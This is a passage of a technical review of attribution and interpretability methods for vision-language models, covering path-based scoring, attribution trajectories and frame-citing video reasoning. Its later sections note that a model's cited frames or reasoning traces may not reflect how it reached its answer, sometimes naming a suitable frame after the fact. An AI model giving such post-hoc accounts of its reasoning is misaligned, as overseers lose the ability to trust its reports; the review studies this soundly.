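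Tokens contribute only to later tokens, so a path in a sequence of *T* tokens has at most *T* − 1 steps, and the series is finite. Multiplying $I - \gamma\widehat W$ by the full series $I + \gamma\widehat W + \gamma^2\widehat W^2 + \dots$ cancels every term except *I*. The inverse of $I - \gamma\widehat W$ therefore gives the exact sum, and the method doesn't have to list the paths.

Each input token *r* then gets the score

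$$u_r = \bigl(1 + \text{In}(r)\bigr) \times \text{Out}(r)$$

Out is the total that reaches the chosen output from token *r*, and In is the total that reaches token *r* from everything before it. The score therefore counts paths that start at the token and paths that pass through it.

In the third stage, VTRACE makes image and text scores comparable. It measures how much the log-probability of the response drops when the image, the prompt text, or both are masked, then uses Shapley values to split the joint drop between image and text. Suppose the drops are 30, 50 and 90, respectively. The image's share is then (30 + 90 − 50)/2 = 35 and the text's is (50 + 90 − 30)/2 = 55. If the path scores add up to 10 for the image and 90 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by about 5.7 so that the totals have a ratio of 35 to 55. This doesn't change the ranking of the image patches.

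### A worked example with two frames

Suppose a model sees frames A and B, writes one reasoning token and then answers. Frame A contributes 0.06 directly to the answer and 0.89 to the reasoning token, which contributes 1.0 to the answer. Frame B contributes 0.11 directly to the answer and nothing else. With the tokens in the order A, B, reasoning, answer, the matrix is

$$\widehat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.89 & 0.06 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.11 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1.0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

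Its square has a single nonzero entry, 0.89 × 1.0 = 0.89, for the path from A through the reasoning token to the answer, and its cube is zero. With a path weight of 0.5, the direct scores are 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 for A and 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 for B, so B looks almost twice as important. The indirect path adds 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.2225 to A, for a total of about 0.25, while B stays at 0.055.

The path weight affects how far A leads, and at very low values it changes the order:

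| Path weight | A, direct | A, through the reasoning token | A, total | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.223 | 0.253 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.110 |

Yuan and colleagues use a path weight of 1 by default. FlashTrace would also reach frame A here, one step back from the reasoning token. The two methods differ more when evidence passes through many tokens and each path carries only a little of it.

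### An officer's cap and six benchmarks

In one example, the answer depends on an officer's cap, and the evidence passes through words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the reasoning trace. Ranking patches by direct contribution puts the cap's patch 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd.

Including longer paths also increases the share of the answer's credit that goes to the image as a whole, from 0.7 percent with direct contributions alone to 1.6 percent with paths of up to two steps, 6.2 percent with up to eight and 8.5 percent with all paths. Part of this increase would occur with almost any matrix, because a token farther from the answer has more tokens in between and therefore more paths to it. If every token contributed 0.001 to every later token, after multiplying by the path weight, a token 1,000 places back would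 get 2.7 times as much credit as the one just before the answer. The image comes before the reasoning, so this effect raises its share whether or not the model used the image.

Insertion and deletion tests are therefore better evidence than the size of the image's share. Yuan and colleagues ran them on Qwen3-VL-8B with MMStar, MathVista, MathVerse, MMMU, MMMU-Pro (the last two contain college-level questions) and VisualPuzzles, a set of logic puzzles. In the joint version, the test removes or restores image patches and question words from one common ranking. These are averages over the six benchmarks, calculated from their results:

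| Method | How it scores tokens | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replaces tokens and measures the change | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | Gradients that include interactions between tokens | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through a network of attention weights | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| Attention rollout | Attention multiplied through the layers | 0.533 | 0.290 |
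| IFR | Direct contributions through the model's components | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance propagation | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | A limited number of hops | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | All paths, with rescaling | 0.614 | 0.182 |

On average, VTRACE improved insertion by 7.1 percent and deletion by 18.0 percent over the best competing method on each benchmark. When only image patches were ranked, the improvements were 6.8 and 9.3 percent. It also led in most comparisons on Qwen3-VL-4B and on InternVL3.5 with 2 and 8 billion parameters. One exception was image-only insertion on VisualPuzzles with the larger InternVL model, where attention rollout did slightly better (0.622 versus 0.617).

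Most of the gain comes from adding up paths. In an ablation, which removes one component at a time, joint insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without the longer paths but only to 0.602 without the rescaling. Correcting the imbalance between image and text scores therefore has a small effect on this test, though the imbalance does exist. In one example, neither IFR nor FlashTrace ranked any image patch in its top ten.

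VTRACE still misses much of the relevant image. Yuan and colleagues blurred the patches of four pictures one at a time and measured how much the response depended on each. In the best case, the fifth of the patches that VTRACE ranked highest accounted for half of the total dependence, compared with 46 percent for the best alternative. In another picture, VTRACE highlighted a snooker player and the table's edge along with the balls, and did worse than AttnLRP. The researchers suggest that VTRACE can miss regions that the reasoning trace doesn't clearly mention, as one would expect, since it relies on paths through that text.

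### Which earlier reasoning the answer draws on

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FlashTrace in *TRAM* to compare successful and failed reasoning. They took equal numbers of correct and incorrect reasoning traces from Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B on MathVision, a benchmark of competition mathematics with pictures. They then traced contributions back from successive points in each trace.

Attribution to the image fell as the reasoning went on, as attention did in earlier studies, but was still measurable late in the trace. Adding hops recovered more of this attribution, so some of the image's late influence comes through text the model has already written. This agrees with Osaka and colleagues' blocking experiments, in which a model no longer needed the image once it had written down the relevant colours.

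The amount of image attribution didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The curves for correct and incorrect traces largely overlapped for InternVL3.5-4B, and for Qwen3-VL-4B the incorrect traces sometimes had more image attribution. Wang and colleagues had found that attention to the image was better sustained in correct responses, but their measure counted only direct attention.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the final answer depended on the reasoning. They divided each trace into 40 parts. Without extra hops, correct answers depended mainly on the text just before them, while incorrect answers depended more on much of the rest of the trace. With more hops, incorrect answers depended more on the beginning of the trace and little on the middle, while correct answers still depended more than incorrect ones on several middle and later parts. They conclude that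 correct reasoning builds on intermediate results, and that the broad direct dependence in incorrect traces may come from early information that the model keeps passing along.

Other explanations are possible. For example, harder questions may produce both more errors and longer traces that keep returning to the start of the problem. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, with traces of similar length, would help control for this. The result also comes from only two 4-billion-parameter models and one benchmark.

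Another experiment in the study gives the interpretation some support. Liu and colleagues summarised the model's internal activity after each reasoning step and fed the summary back into later steps, without retraining. On MathVision, this raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 42.4 to 45.0 percent. A visual summary used the same way raised it to 43.3 percent, and random noise lowered it to 42.0 percent. But the result depends heavily on where the summary comes from, since taking it from the attention output lowered accuracy to 40.2 percent. Removing specific intermediate results from the trace would test the interpretation more directly.

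### Can the tests confirm indirect contributions?

The main VTRACE evaluation attributes the complete response, including the reasoning trace. In the two-frame example, this makes the reasoning token a target too, so frame A's 0.89 counts as a direct contribution. With a path weight of 0.5, the direct scores are 0.5 × (0.89 + 0.06) = 0.475 for A and 0.055 for B, so A ranks first even without indirect paths. In the ablation, longer paths improve the ranking for complete responses, but this doesn't establish that they recover the evidence behind the answer alone.

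Testing the answer alone is also hard, because the evaluation keeps the original text fixed. Removing frame A may then hardly affect the answer, as with the red car, and a score that correctly counts indirect contributions would look wrong. A fair test would let the model write new traces without the evidence and record how often it still gives the original answer. Yuan and colleagues don't report such a test for the officer's cap or for any benchmark.

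The paths are also approximations. The matrix records what attention transfers between tokens, but it leaves out the step in which the model chooses its next word, which is how evidence first gets into the text. Because the matrix also averages over layers, a path can combine a transfer from frame 5 to frame 8 in layer 20 with one from frame 8 to the question in layer 10, even though layer 10 runs first and can't use information that reaches frame 8 only in layer 20.

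VTRACE also treats the attention weights as given. If the word "cap" in the question makes the model attend to the officer's head, VTRACE credits the image patch for the information it supplies but doesn't credit the word for directing attention there. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with chosen words masked, while keeping the response fixed. Suppose masking lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value it multiplies from 5 to 1. Their product falls from 3.0 to 0.2, a difference of 2.8. DeltaTrace splits this difference into the change in value times the average weight, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the change in weight times the average value, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, then traces both parts further back.

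Applying such rules throughout the network gives each word a positive or negative score, and the scores add up exactly to the measured change in the response's log-probability. VTRACE's scores have neither property. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 text tasks. FlashTrace did better on some others, such as retrieving eight items at once (0.352 versus 0.429). DeltaTrace hasn't been compared with VTRACE. Its scores still describe a fixed response, so it has the same difficulty with evidence that would have changed the text.

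The path weight is also chosen empirically. A value of 1 gave VTRACE its best scores, but when Yuan and colleagues added the same sum over paths to IFR, the best value was around 0.5. The size of an indirect score therefore can't be read as the fraction of the answer that came through the text. The rescaling stage gives VTRACE a small advantage in the joint test because both use the same kind of measurement, the probability of the fixed response after masking. However, the ablation shows that rescaling contributes little to the result.

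### Grouping tokens by frame

None of these methods has been tested on video. FlashTrace and DeltaTrace were tested on text, and the VTRACE and TRAM studies define the visual input as one image. Frames A and B are a made-up example of what VTRACE could do.

The matrix would need no change, because it already includes contributions from one visual token to another. If frame 8's tokens pick up evidence from frame 5 before the model writes anything, the sum includes the paths from frame 5 through frame 8. An experimenter could add up the scores of each frame's 144 tokens to get one score for each of the eight frames.

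Merging each frame's patches into a single unit before adding up the paths can create a false path. Suppose one patch of frame 5 contributes to a patch showing the sky in frame 6, while a different patch of frame 6, showing the car, contributes to the answer. No path leads from frame 5 to the answer, but one appears if the patches of each frame are merged first. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in diffusion models (a different type of generative network), groups positions only after tracing. The contributions it traces can be positive or negative, so grouping them first could hide a source whose positive and negative parts cancel.

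The score $u_r$ also credits a token with paths that only pass through it, so late frames can get credit for evidence from earlier ones. If frame A in the example also contributed 0.5 to frame B, B's score would rise from 0.055 to 0.069 with a path weight of 0.5, although B's picture adds nothing new. Using only the outgoing part avoids this but favours early frames, which have more paths to the answer. With equal contributions of 0.001, a token in frame 1 would score 2.7 times as much as the matching token in frame 8. Including the incoming part exactly cancels this advantage in the uniform case. Reporting scores with and without the incoming part would at least show which frame rankings depend on the choice.

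The rescaling stage doesn't help compare frames, since it multiplies all image scores by the same number. Treating eight frames and the text as nine separate players would require measuring 2⁹ = 512 combinations instead of four. Those measurements would already give a Shapley value for every frame, so the paths would be needed only to find which patches and sentences the evidence passed through.

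Separate photographs may also have different numbers of tokens. Adding up the token scores for each photograph then favours large photographs, while averaging them penalises a photograph in which a small detail determines the answer.

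## Attribution trajectories in successful and failed reasoning

Liu and colleagues found that the total attribution to the image did not separate right answers from wrong ones. How attribution moves between parts of the image may be more informative. Kang and colleagues, who presented vStream at ICML 2026, used it to track this movement in successful and failed reasoning traces.

### How vStream scores a reasoning step

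vStream first divides the image into regions. DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, turns each patch into a vector, and a clustering algorithm merges patches with similar vectors. This gives 16 to 128 regions per image, with a median of 42 for mathematics problems and 75 for charts and website screenshots. A region may be an object, a block of text or part of a diagram. DINOv3 receives the picture as 196 patches, so a typical region covers only three to five of them.

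As outlined earlier, vStream then measures the effects of hiding 32 random combinations of regions per training example and learns to predict them from attention. For a reasoning step *S* and a region *k*, vStream averages the attention weights from the step's tokens to the region's visual tokens, separately for each head *h* in each layer *ℓ*. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has 1,152 such averages per region. The estimator multiplies each by a learned coefficient and adds them up:

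$$\hat\Delta_k(S) = \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\, a^{(\ell,h)}_{S,k}$$

The coefficients are the same for every region, step and image. Training adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 32 combinations. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so vStream's scores show which regions matter more but not how large their effects are. vStream also treats the effect of hiding several regions as the sum of their separate effects, so it can't capture redundant or joint evidence.

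vStream stores the attention weights as the model writes. A step ends at a full stop, a line break or a list item. A background process then scores the regions while the model writes the next step.

### Accuracy and speed

In the earlier comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, vStream ranked regions about as well as relevance propagation (0.72 versus 0.71) and was about 108 times faster. On code, however, Kang and colleagues report that vStream scored 0.69, below the Token Activation Map (0.72) and relevance propagation (0.73).

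The evaluation also included direct removal, which hides regions and measures the change. Averaged over four models, direct removal scored 0.72 for agreement with removal effects and vStream scored 0.70, but direct removal took 71 times as long. Its 0.72 is surprising because it should agree perfectly with removal effects. Random scores also agreed more than expected, at about 0.30.

Both results make sense if the test hides random combinations of regions, as the metric's name (linear datamodeling score) usually implies. Hiding more regions generally does more damage, and even random positive scores add up to more when the combination is larger. But the effects of hiding single regions don't add up exactly to the effect of hiding them together. If so, 0.72 is close to the best that any method with one score per region can do.

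### Path length and tortuosity

At each step, vStream produces a list with one score per region. Kang and colleagues keep the 32 highest scores and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to reduce them to a point in three dimensions. A trace with *n* steps becomes a sequence of points $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and two measures describe its shape:

$$\text{path length} = \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \lVert z_{s+1} - z_s \rVert, \qquad \text{tortuosity} = \frac{\text{path length}}{\lVert z_n - z_1 \rVert}$$

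Path length is the total distance travelled, and tortuosity is that length divided by the straight-line distance from start to end. A trace that moves 3 units in one direction and then 4 at a right angle has a path length of 7, ends 5 units from its start and has a tortuosity of 1.4. A straight path has a tortuosity of 1. The ratio becomes very large when a trace ends near its starting point, which could happen when a model checks its answer against the object it began with.

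These are the averages for 1,500 successful and 1,500 failed traces per model:

| Model | Path length, successful | Path length, failed | Tortuosity, successful | Tortuosity, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.003 | 0.006 | 13.7 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.004 | 0.007 | 14.8 | 28.3 |
| MiMo-VL | 0.003 | 0.005 | 11.9 | 22.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 15.2 | 27.9 |

The difference between successful and failed traces has the same direction in all four models and is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily. For Qwen3-VL, the standard deviation of tortuosity is 12.0 among successful traces and 26.1 among failed ones, about as large as the averages.

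Kang and colleagues interpret the difference as hypothesis switching. In their account, successful traces quickly come to rely on a consistent set of regions, while failed traces keep changing which regions they rely on.

### Fixation and wandering

They then divided failures into two kinds using POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. A hallucination involves an object that isn't in the picture, and the other errors count as reasoning failures. A third measure, concentration, describes how far attribution gathers on a few regions:

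| Outcome | Path length | Tortuosity | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.004 | 5.6 | 0.209 |
| Reasoning failure | 0.006 | 9.4 | 0.196 |
| Hallucination | 0.005 | 8.0 | 0.228 |

Kang and colleagues call the pattern in hallucinations "fixation", where attribution stays concentrated on one wrong object, and the pattern in reasoning failures "wandering", where attribution is spread out and moves between regions. Across 2,000 captions of ordinary photographs, they also found that captions with more concentrated attribution tended to mention more objects that weren't there (rank correlation 0.46).

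Hallucinations have higher average concentration than reasoning failures, but concentration does not reliably classify a single trace. The standard deviations are nearly twice the difference between the two averages. If the values are normally distributed, a randomly chosen hallucination has higher concentration than a reasoning failure about 65 percent of the time, and higher than a success about 59 percent of the time.

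The path measures also fit fixation poorly. If a model stays on one object, its attribution should move less than in a successful case, but hallucinations had longer and more tortuous paths than successes. When discussing failure cases, Kang and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which attribution often becomes diffuse when a model hallucinates, and they propose using diffuse maps to detect hallucination. They give no figures for this, so the evidence for fixation is better, but anyone building a detector would need to know which pattern to look for.

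### Do failing models change their minds?

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer option after each reasoning step in 18 models, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Their results cast doubt on hypothesis switching. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the probability of that answer stayed high or rose. Models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few, so many errors came from reinforcing an early mistake.

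Models do revise some of their answers. Those trained to reason corrected more of their initial errors than other models did, and their accuracy on MathVerse rose steadily as they kept more of the reasoning trace.

Both findings can be true if a model keeps the same answer while searching different parts of the image for evidence to support it. Recording region scores and answer probabilities on the same traces would show whether visual support shifts between regions when the preferred answer changes or while it stays the same.

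### Movement from estimation error

Kang and colleagues trained the estimator only on examples the model answered correctly, and they warn that it may be less well calibrated on incorrect traces. Their measurements support this warning, since the agreement between predicted and measured effects stayed stable on successful traces but began to fall about 20 percent of the way through failed ones.

They present this decline as a second, independent early warning. It also weakens the first one, because tortuosity is then calculated from less accurate scores. If support gradually shifts from one region to another, random errors lengthen the path more than the straight line between its endpoints, so tortuosity rises. The decline can also happen without larger errors. If the model starts to ignore the image, the real effects shrink and the same errors become larger by comparison. The second warning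 isn't available in real time, since measuring the agreement requires the removals that vStream is meant to avoid.

Even small errors in the scores can largely determine tortuosity. Suppose a model relies on the same regions throughout 20 steps, and the scores differ only by random error. Each of the 19 moves is then about as long as the distance between the first and last points, so tortuosity is about 19, however small the errors are. That is higher than the average for successful traces in any of the four models.

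Exact removal would show how much of the wandering is real. With teacher forcing, a single forward pass scores every step of a finished trace, so an image with 50 regions needs 51 passes, one for each hidden region and one with nothing hidden. A sample of 300 traces would need about 15,000 passes. Kang and colleagues estimate that 16,000 passes take two to four hours on one GPU.

### Which region is which

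Claims of hypothesis switching are about particular regions, so the trajectory has to record which region each score belongs to. Keeping only the 32 highest scores may lose this information.

Suppose regions A, B and C have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at one step, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 at the next. Most of the support has moved from A to B. If each region keeps its own place in the list, the distance between the two steps is 0.57. If the scores are sorted from highest to lowest, both steps become 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and the distance is zero. Sorted lists differ only when the score values change, such as when A falls from 0.6 to 0.4 but remains the highest.

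In the paper, Kang and colleagues describe this step as a way to compare images with different numbers of regions. On their project page, they write only that they keep the "top-32 entries" at each step. It is unclear from either description whether each region keeps the same position or the entries are sorted. Sorting would make sense for a plot that combines many images, because the seventh region in one image is unrelated to the seventh in another. But in a single trace, sorting would remove the information that the interpretation depends on. Checking the code would settle this, but Kang and colleagues had not released it as of April 2026.

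The scores can also move when the model isn't switching regions. A step of pure algebra doesn't use the picture, so its scores should be close to zero. In a trace that alternates between reading one label and calculating with it, the scores would move away from zero and back each time, even though the trace used only that label.

### Trace length and question difficulty

Path length is a sum over steps, so longer traces have longer paths unless they move less at each step. In the random-error example, tortuosity also grows in proportion to the number of steps. Failed traces with twice as many steps as successful ones would therefore have about twice the path length and twice the tortuosity. The measured ratios for Qwen3-VL are 2.0 for path length and 1.9 for tortuosity.

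Kang and colleagues don't report a control for trace length, and failed traces are often longer, though this depends on the model. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports longer traces for incorrect answers on three sets of text-only mathematics problems. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), also on text-only mathematics, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3 percent at its best trace length and 44.4 percent in the longest tenth of traces, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4 percent right in its longest tenth. On visual problems, *You Only Think Once* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed reasoning in small Qwen3.5 models often loops or runs out of tokens before reaching an answer.

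The type of question also affects the measures. Successful traces on POPE had an average tortuosity of 5.6, compared with 13.7 for Qwen3-VL's successful traces in the main comparison. Even the reasoning failures on POPE averaged 9.4, which is lower than the successes in the main comparison. A threshold chosen on one kind of question could therefore be useless on another. The gap between success and failure was smaller on POPE, where the questions are all of one type, but it didn't disappear.

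Difficulty could produce the same gap, because a hard question may require more regions and also lead to more errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) shows how to separate these influences when comparing the wording of right and wrong traces. It fits a regression that includes trace length and the identity of the question. For tortuosity, the equivalent would be:

$$\text{tortuosity} \sim \text{correct} + \log(\text{number of steps}) + \text{question}$$

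This analysis compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same question after allowing for length, so it needs several traces per question, including both right and wrong ones. In their main evaluation, Kang and colleagues always take the most probable next token, which gives one trace per question. If they did the same here, each question appears only as a success or only as a failure for a given model, and the analysis can't separate the question's difficulty from the outcome.

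### What an AUC of 0.69 means for a user

Kang and colleagues also used tortuosity to predict failure before a trace was finished. At 30 percent of the way through, the prediction had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.69. This means that a randomly chosen failed trace had a 69 percent chance of getting a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

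A user has to choose a threshold and act on each warning. The table shows what to expect from 100 traces if 30 of them will fail and the scores follow bell curves of equal width:

| Share of successful traces flagged | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 22 | 7 |
| 20% | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 28 |

About half the warnings are wrong at the first two thresholds, and more than half at the third. They could help decide which traces a person should read first, but they are too unreliable for stopping the model automatically.

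The 30 percent point also depends on a trace's final length, which is unknown while the model is still writing it. If a successful trace has 20 steps and a failed one has 40, the 30 percent point comes at step 6 in the first and step 12 in the second. With random error alone, their tortuosities would be about 5 and 11, and the prediction would succeed because it uses the final length. Comparing all traces after the same number of steps would remove this advantage.

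Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by checking at regular token positions. They train a small linear classifier on the model's internal vectors and the number of tokens used so far to estimate the probability that the reasoning will reach the right answer. If the estimate falls below 0.118, their method stops the reasoning and takes a vote among short, direct answers. On MathVision, this raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 40.1 percent with ordinary reasoning to 57.3 percent. Most of the gain probably comes from the vote, since eight direct answers without long reasoning already reached 54.5 percent.

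Tortuosity alone could hardly support such a rule. If 70 percent of traces succeed, a warning would have to be about 17 times as common among failures as among successes to lower the chance of success to 0.118. Under the bell curves used for the table, almost no trace would score high enough to reach that ratio.

Internal vectors can also show when a model is ready to answer. *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) trained a detector to stop the reasoning at that point. On MMStar it removed 79.1 percent of the reasoning tokens, and average accuracy rose by 3.13 points. If much of a trace comes after the model is ready to answer, that part may also account for much of the trace's path length. Measuring trajectories only until the model is ready would show whether failed traces wander while it is still working out its answer.

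### From 50 regions to 3,200

All these trajectories come from single images, and Kang and colleagues leave video and multi-image reasoning to future work. The most obvious difficulty is the number of regions to score. A video with 64 frames and 50 regions per frame has 3,200 regions, so removing them one at a time takes 3,200 forward passes per trace, compared with 50 for a single image. At the speed Kang and colleagues report, this would take roughly 25 to 50 minutes, and longer in practice because each pass has to process 64 frames.

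An experimenter could first remove whole frames one at a time, which takes 64 passes, and then test the 50 regions in each of the four most important frames, for a total of 264 passes. This would miss an object that appears in many frames, since removing any one of those frames would have little effect.

vStream would still be fast once trained. For a trace of 2,000 tokens and an image with 50 regions, Kang and colleagues calculate about 78 million multiplications. With 3,200 units the number rises to 5 billion, which is less than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate one token.

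Training is harder to extend because random masks rarely remove redundant evidence. Each mask hides about half of the regions, so if a red car appears in ten frames as ten separate units, a mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding all ten. Even if all 2,000 training examples contained such a car, only about 62 of the 64,000 masks would hide it completely. In the rest, the car would still be visible in at least one frame, so the estimator would learn that hiding it has little effect.

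### Keeping one identity for each object

Treating the car as one unit across all frames solves this problem, because a random mask then hides the whole car half the time. It also keeps the attribution trajectory steady when a model relies on the car in frame 3 at one step and on the same car in frame 4 at the next. With separate units, the trajectory would show all the support moving from one unit to another, just as it would if the model had switched from the car to a tree.

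Clustering each frame separately can't make this connection because the region numbering restarts in every frame. Matching regions by their position on the grid might work for a fixed camera and objects that barely move. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, letting patches draw only on the same or neighbouring positions in earlier frames hardly changed the answers. But with this method, a car that drives across the picture would still get several identities.

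Existing tracking models can link an object's appearances across frames. *Unleashing the Potential of Multimodal LLMs for Zero-Shot Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (2025) compares three of them in a system that locates a described object in space and time, and a stronger tracker improved the results. The computation is manageable. The system in *Detector-Empowered Video Large Language Model for Efficient Spatio-Temporal Grounding* (2025), which also links objects across frames, used 37.4 gigabytes of memory with 64 frames.

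Tracking errors would become attribution errors. For example, if two people cross paths and the tracker swaps their identities, a model that relies on the same person throughout would appear to switch to the other.

Treating each tracked object as a single unit for the whole video also discards time. If the question is whether a door is opening or closing, hiding the door in every frame shows that the door matters, but not which moments matter. A compromise would be to divide each tracked object into short segments. A video with 50 objects, each divided into up to eight segments of eight frames, would have at most 400 units.

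### When a comparison looks like wandering

Even perfect tracking leaves a problem with questions about change. To decide whether the red car is closer to the bus in frame 6 than in frame 3, a model may examine frame 3, then frame 6, then return to each to check. Suppose each step relies entirely on one frame, which gets a score of 1 while all others get 0. Any move between two different frames then has length √2, or about 1.41:

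| Frames used in four steps | Path length | Tortuosity | Different frames used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 3, 6 (careful comparison) | 4.24 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 7, 6 (aimless search) | 4.24 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 6, 6 (one frame after the other) | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 (frame 6 ignored) | 0 | undefined | 1 |

The careful comparison and the aimless search have the same path length and tortuosity. The model that ignores frame 6 has the shortest path, even though it lacks half the evidence and can only guess the answer. A measure that treats short paths as a sign of good reasoning would therefore rank its trace highest.

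Counting distinct frames separates the first two rows, but it doesn't show that the model compared the frames. A sentence such as "the gap is smaller now" should depend on frames 3 and 6 together. Removing each frame alone and then both would measure their interaction at that step and take three forward passes. Testing all 64 frames this way takes 64 passes for the single removals and 2,016 for the pairs. With 3,200 regions, there are more than five million pairs.

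## The frames a model cites and the frames it uses

When a model writes "the gap is smaller in frame 6 than in frame 3", anyone can check the claim by looking at the two frames. That check doesn't show whether the model used those frames to reach its answer. The model may have guessed from the wording of the question, or taken the evidence from frame 7, and then named a frame that fits. The same doubt arose in Li's building example, in which a model wrote about one photograph while attending mostly to another.

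Several research groups have trained or prompted models to cite moments in a video as evidence for their answers. The groups mostly measure whether the cited moments are relevant and whether accuracy improves. None of the main video experiments described below removes a cited frame to see whether the answer changes.

### Training models to write frame numbers

In *Chain-of-Frames*, Ghazanfari, Croce and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 164,186 questions, most of them with reasoning traces that mention frames by number. About 104,000 concern real videos. For these, Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, wrote the questions, traces and answers from the source dataset's captions of key frames, without access to the video. The remaining questions, about 60,000, use CLEVRER, a set of synthetic clips of simple objects that move and collide. Its annotations record where each object is in each frame,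 so fixed templates can turn them into sentences about which objects collide in which frame.

The trained model receives 30 evenly spaced frames. InternVL models already place a text label such as "Frame-5" before each frame, so a frame number in the reasoning matches a label in the input.

To find out whether the numbers matter, Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained a model on the same traces with phrases like "In Frame 1" replaced by "In the video". These are the accuracies of InternVL2.5-4B, in percent:

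| Training | VSI-Bench | Video-MME | MVBench | VidHal | EventHallusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 33.5 | 54.7 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 67.4 |
| Traces without frame numbers | 34.3 | 58.6 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 53.1 |
| Traces with frame numbers | 36.9 | 59.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 71.2 |

Training with frame numbers raised scores on the first four benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The 18.1-point gap on EventHallusion, which tests whether models hallucinate events, is partly due to the prompt. When the model trained without frame numbers answered directly instead of reasoning first, it scored 62.5 percent, which reduces the gap to 8.7 points. The MVBench scores may overstate both trained models' ability, because 5 of the benchmark's 20 tasks draw partly on CLEVRER's test videos.

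So frame numbers improve accuracy somewhat, at least in this model, possibly because writing "Frame 5" helps the model attend to the tokens that follow the matching label. Researchers could test this with attention knockout, by blocking attention from the sentence that cites frame 5 to that frame's tokens and measuring how much less probable the sentence's description of the frame becomes.

The training doesn't guarantee that the frame references show how the model reaches its decisions, although Ghazanfari and colleagues write that they give direct insight into this. It teaches the model to write traces like those produced from captions or annotations, which name the frames where the evidence appears. A model could learn to do that equally well by working out an answer some other way and then naming a suitable frame.

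### Rewarding timestamps and consistency

In some traces, the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the question is how many transactions Visa handles in a day. At 1:45, the video shows a figure of 23,666 transactions per second, which is about 2.04 billion a day. Two earlier video models chose option A in their reasoning and then answered E. The Video-R2 model cites the figure at 1:45 and converts it to a daily total.

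The researchers measure consistency as the share of correct final answers that match the conclusion of the reasoning. They also report a "Video Attention Score", which is a language model's rating of how much the reasoning trace appears to rely on the video. The score measures claimed reliance and, despite its name, doesn't use attention weights.

Video-R2 starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first learns to imitate 10,467 traces with timestamps, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after receiving the video and the correct answer. Reinforcement learning on another 4,804 examples then rewards correct answers, the required format and accurate timestamps. For the timestamp reward, a language model extracts each claim of the form "at this time, this happens" and compares it with the claims in Gemini's trace:

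$$\text{timestamp reward} = g \times \frac{\text{claims that match in time and meaning}}{\text{all timestamped claims in the model's trace}}$$

The factor *g* is 1 if the reasoning agrees with the final answer and 0 otherwise. A trace with three matching claims out of four gets 0.75 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks as Maaz and colleagues add each part of the training:

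| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Claimed reliance on the video (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to reason | 47.3 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| After imitating traces | 48.9 | 96.8 | 69.7 |
| With rewards for answer and format | 52.3 | 76.8 | 68.0 |
| With timestamp reward | 52.7 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| With timestamp reward only for consistent traces | 53.0 | 81.6 | 69.4 |

The paper gives 61.5 for claimed reliance in the third row, but its separate averages for the two groups of benchmarks imply 68.0. The gain from the timestamp reward is therefore about 2 points, not the reported 8.4.

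Inconsistency between a trace and the model's answer is much stronger evidence against the trace than consistency is in its favour. In the final version, the reasoning still doesn't lead to the model's answer in 18 percent of correct responses, so the moments cited there can't fully explain the answer. Imitation taught the model to write reasoning that agreed with nearly every correct answer, but left it less accurate than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering directly (48.9 versus 51.9 percent).

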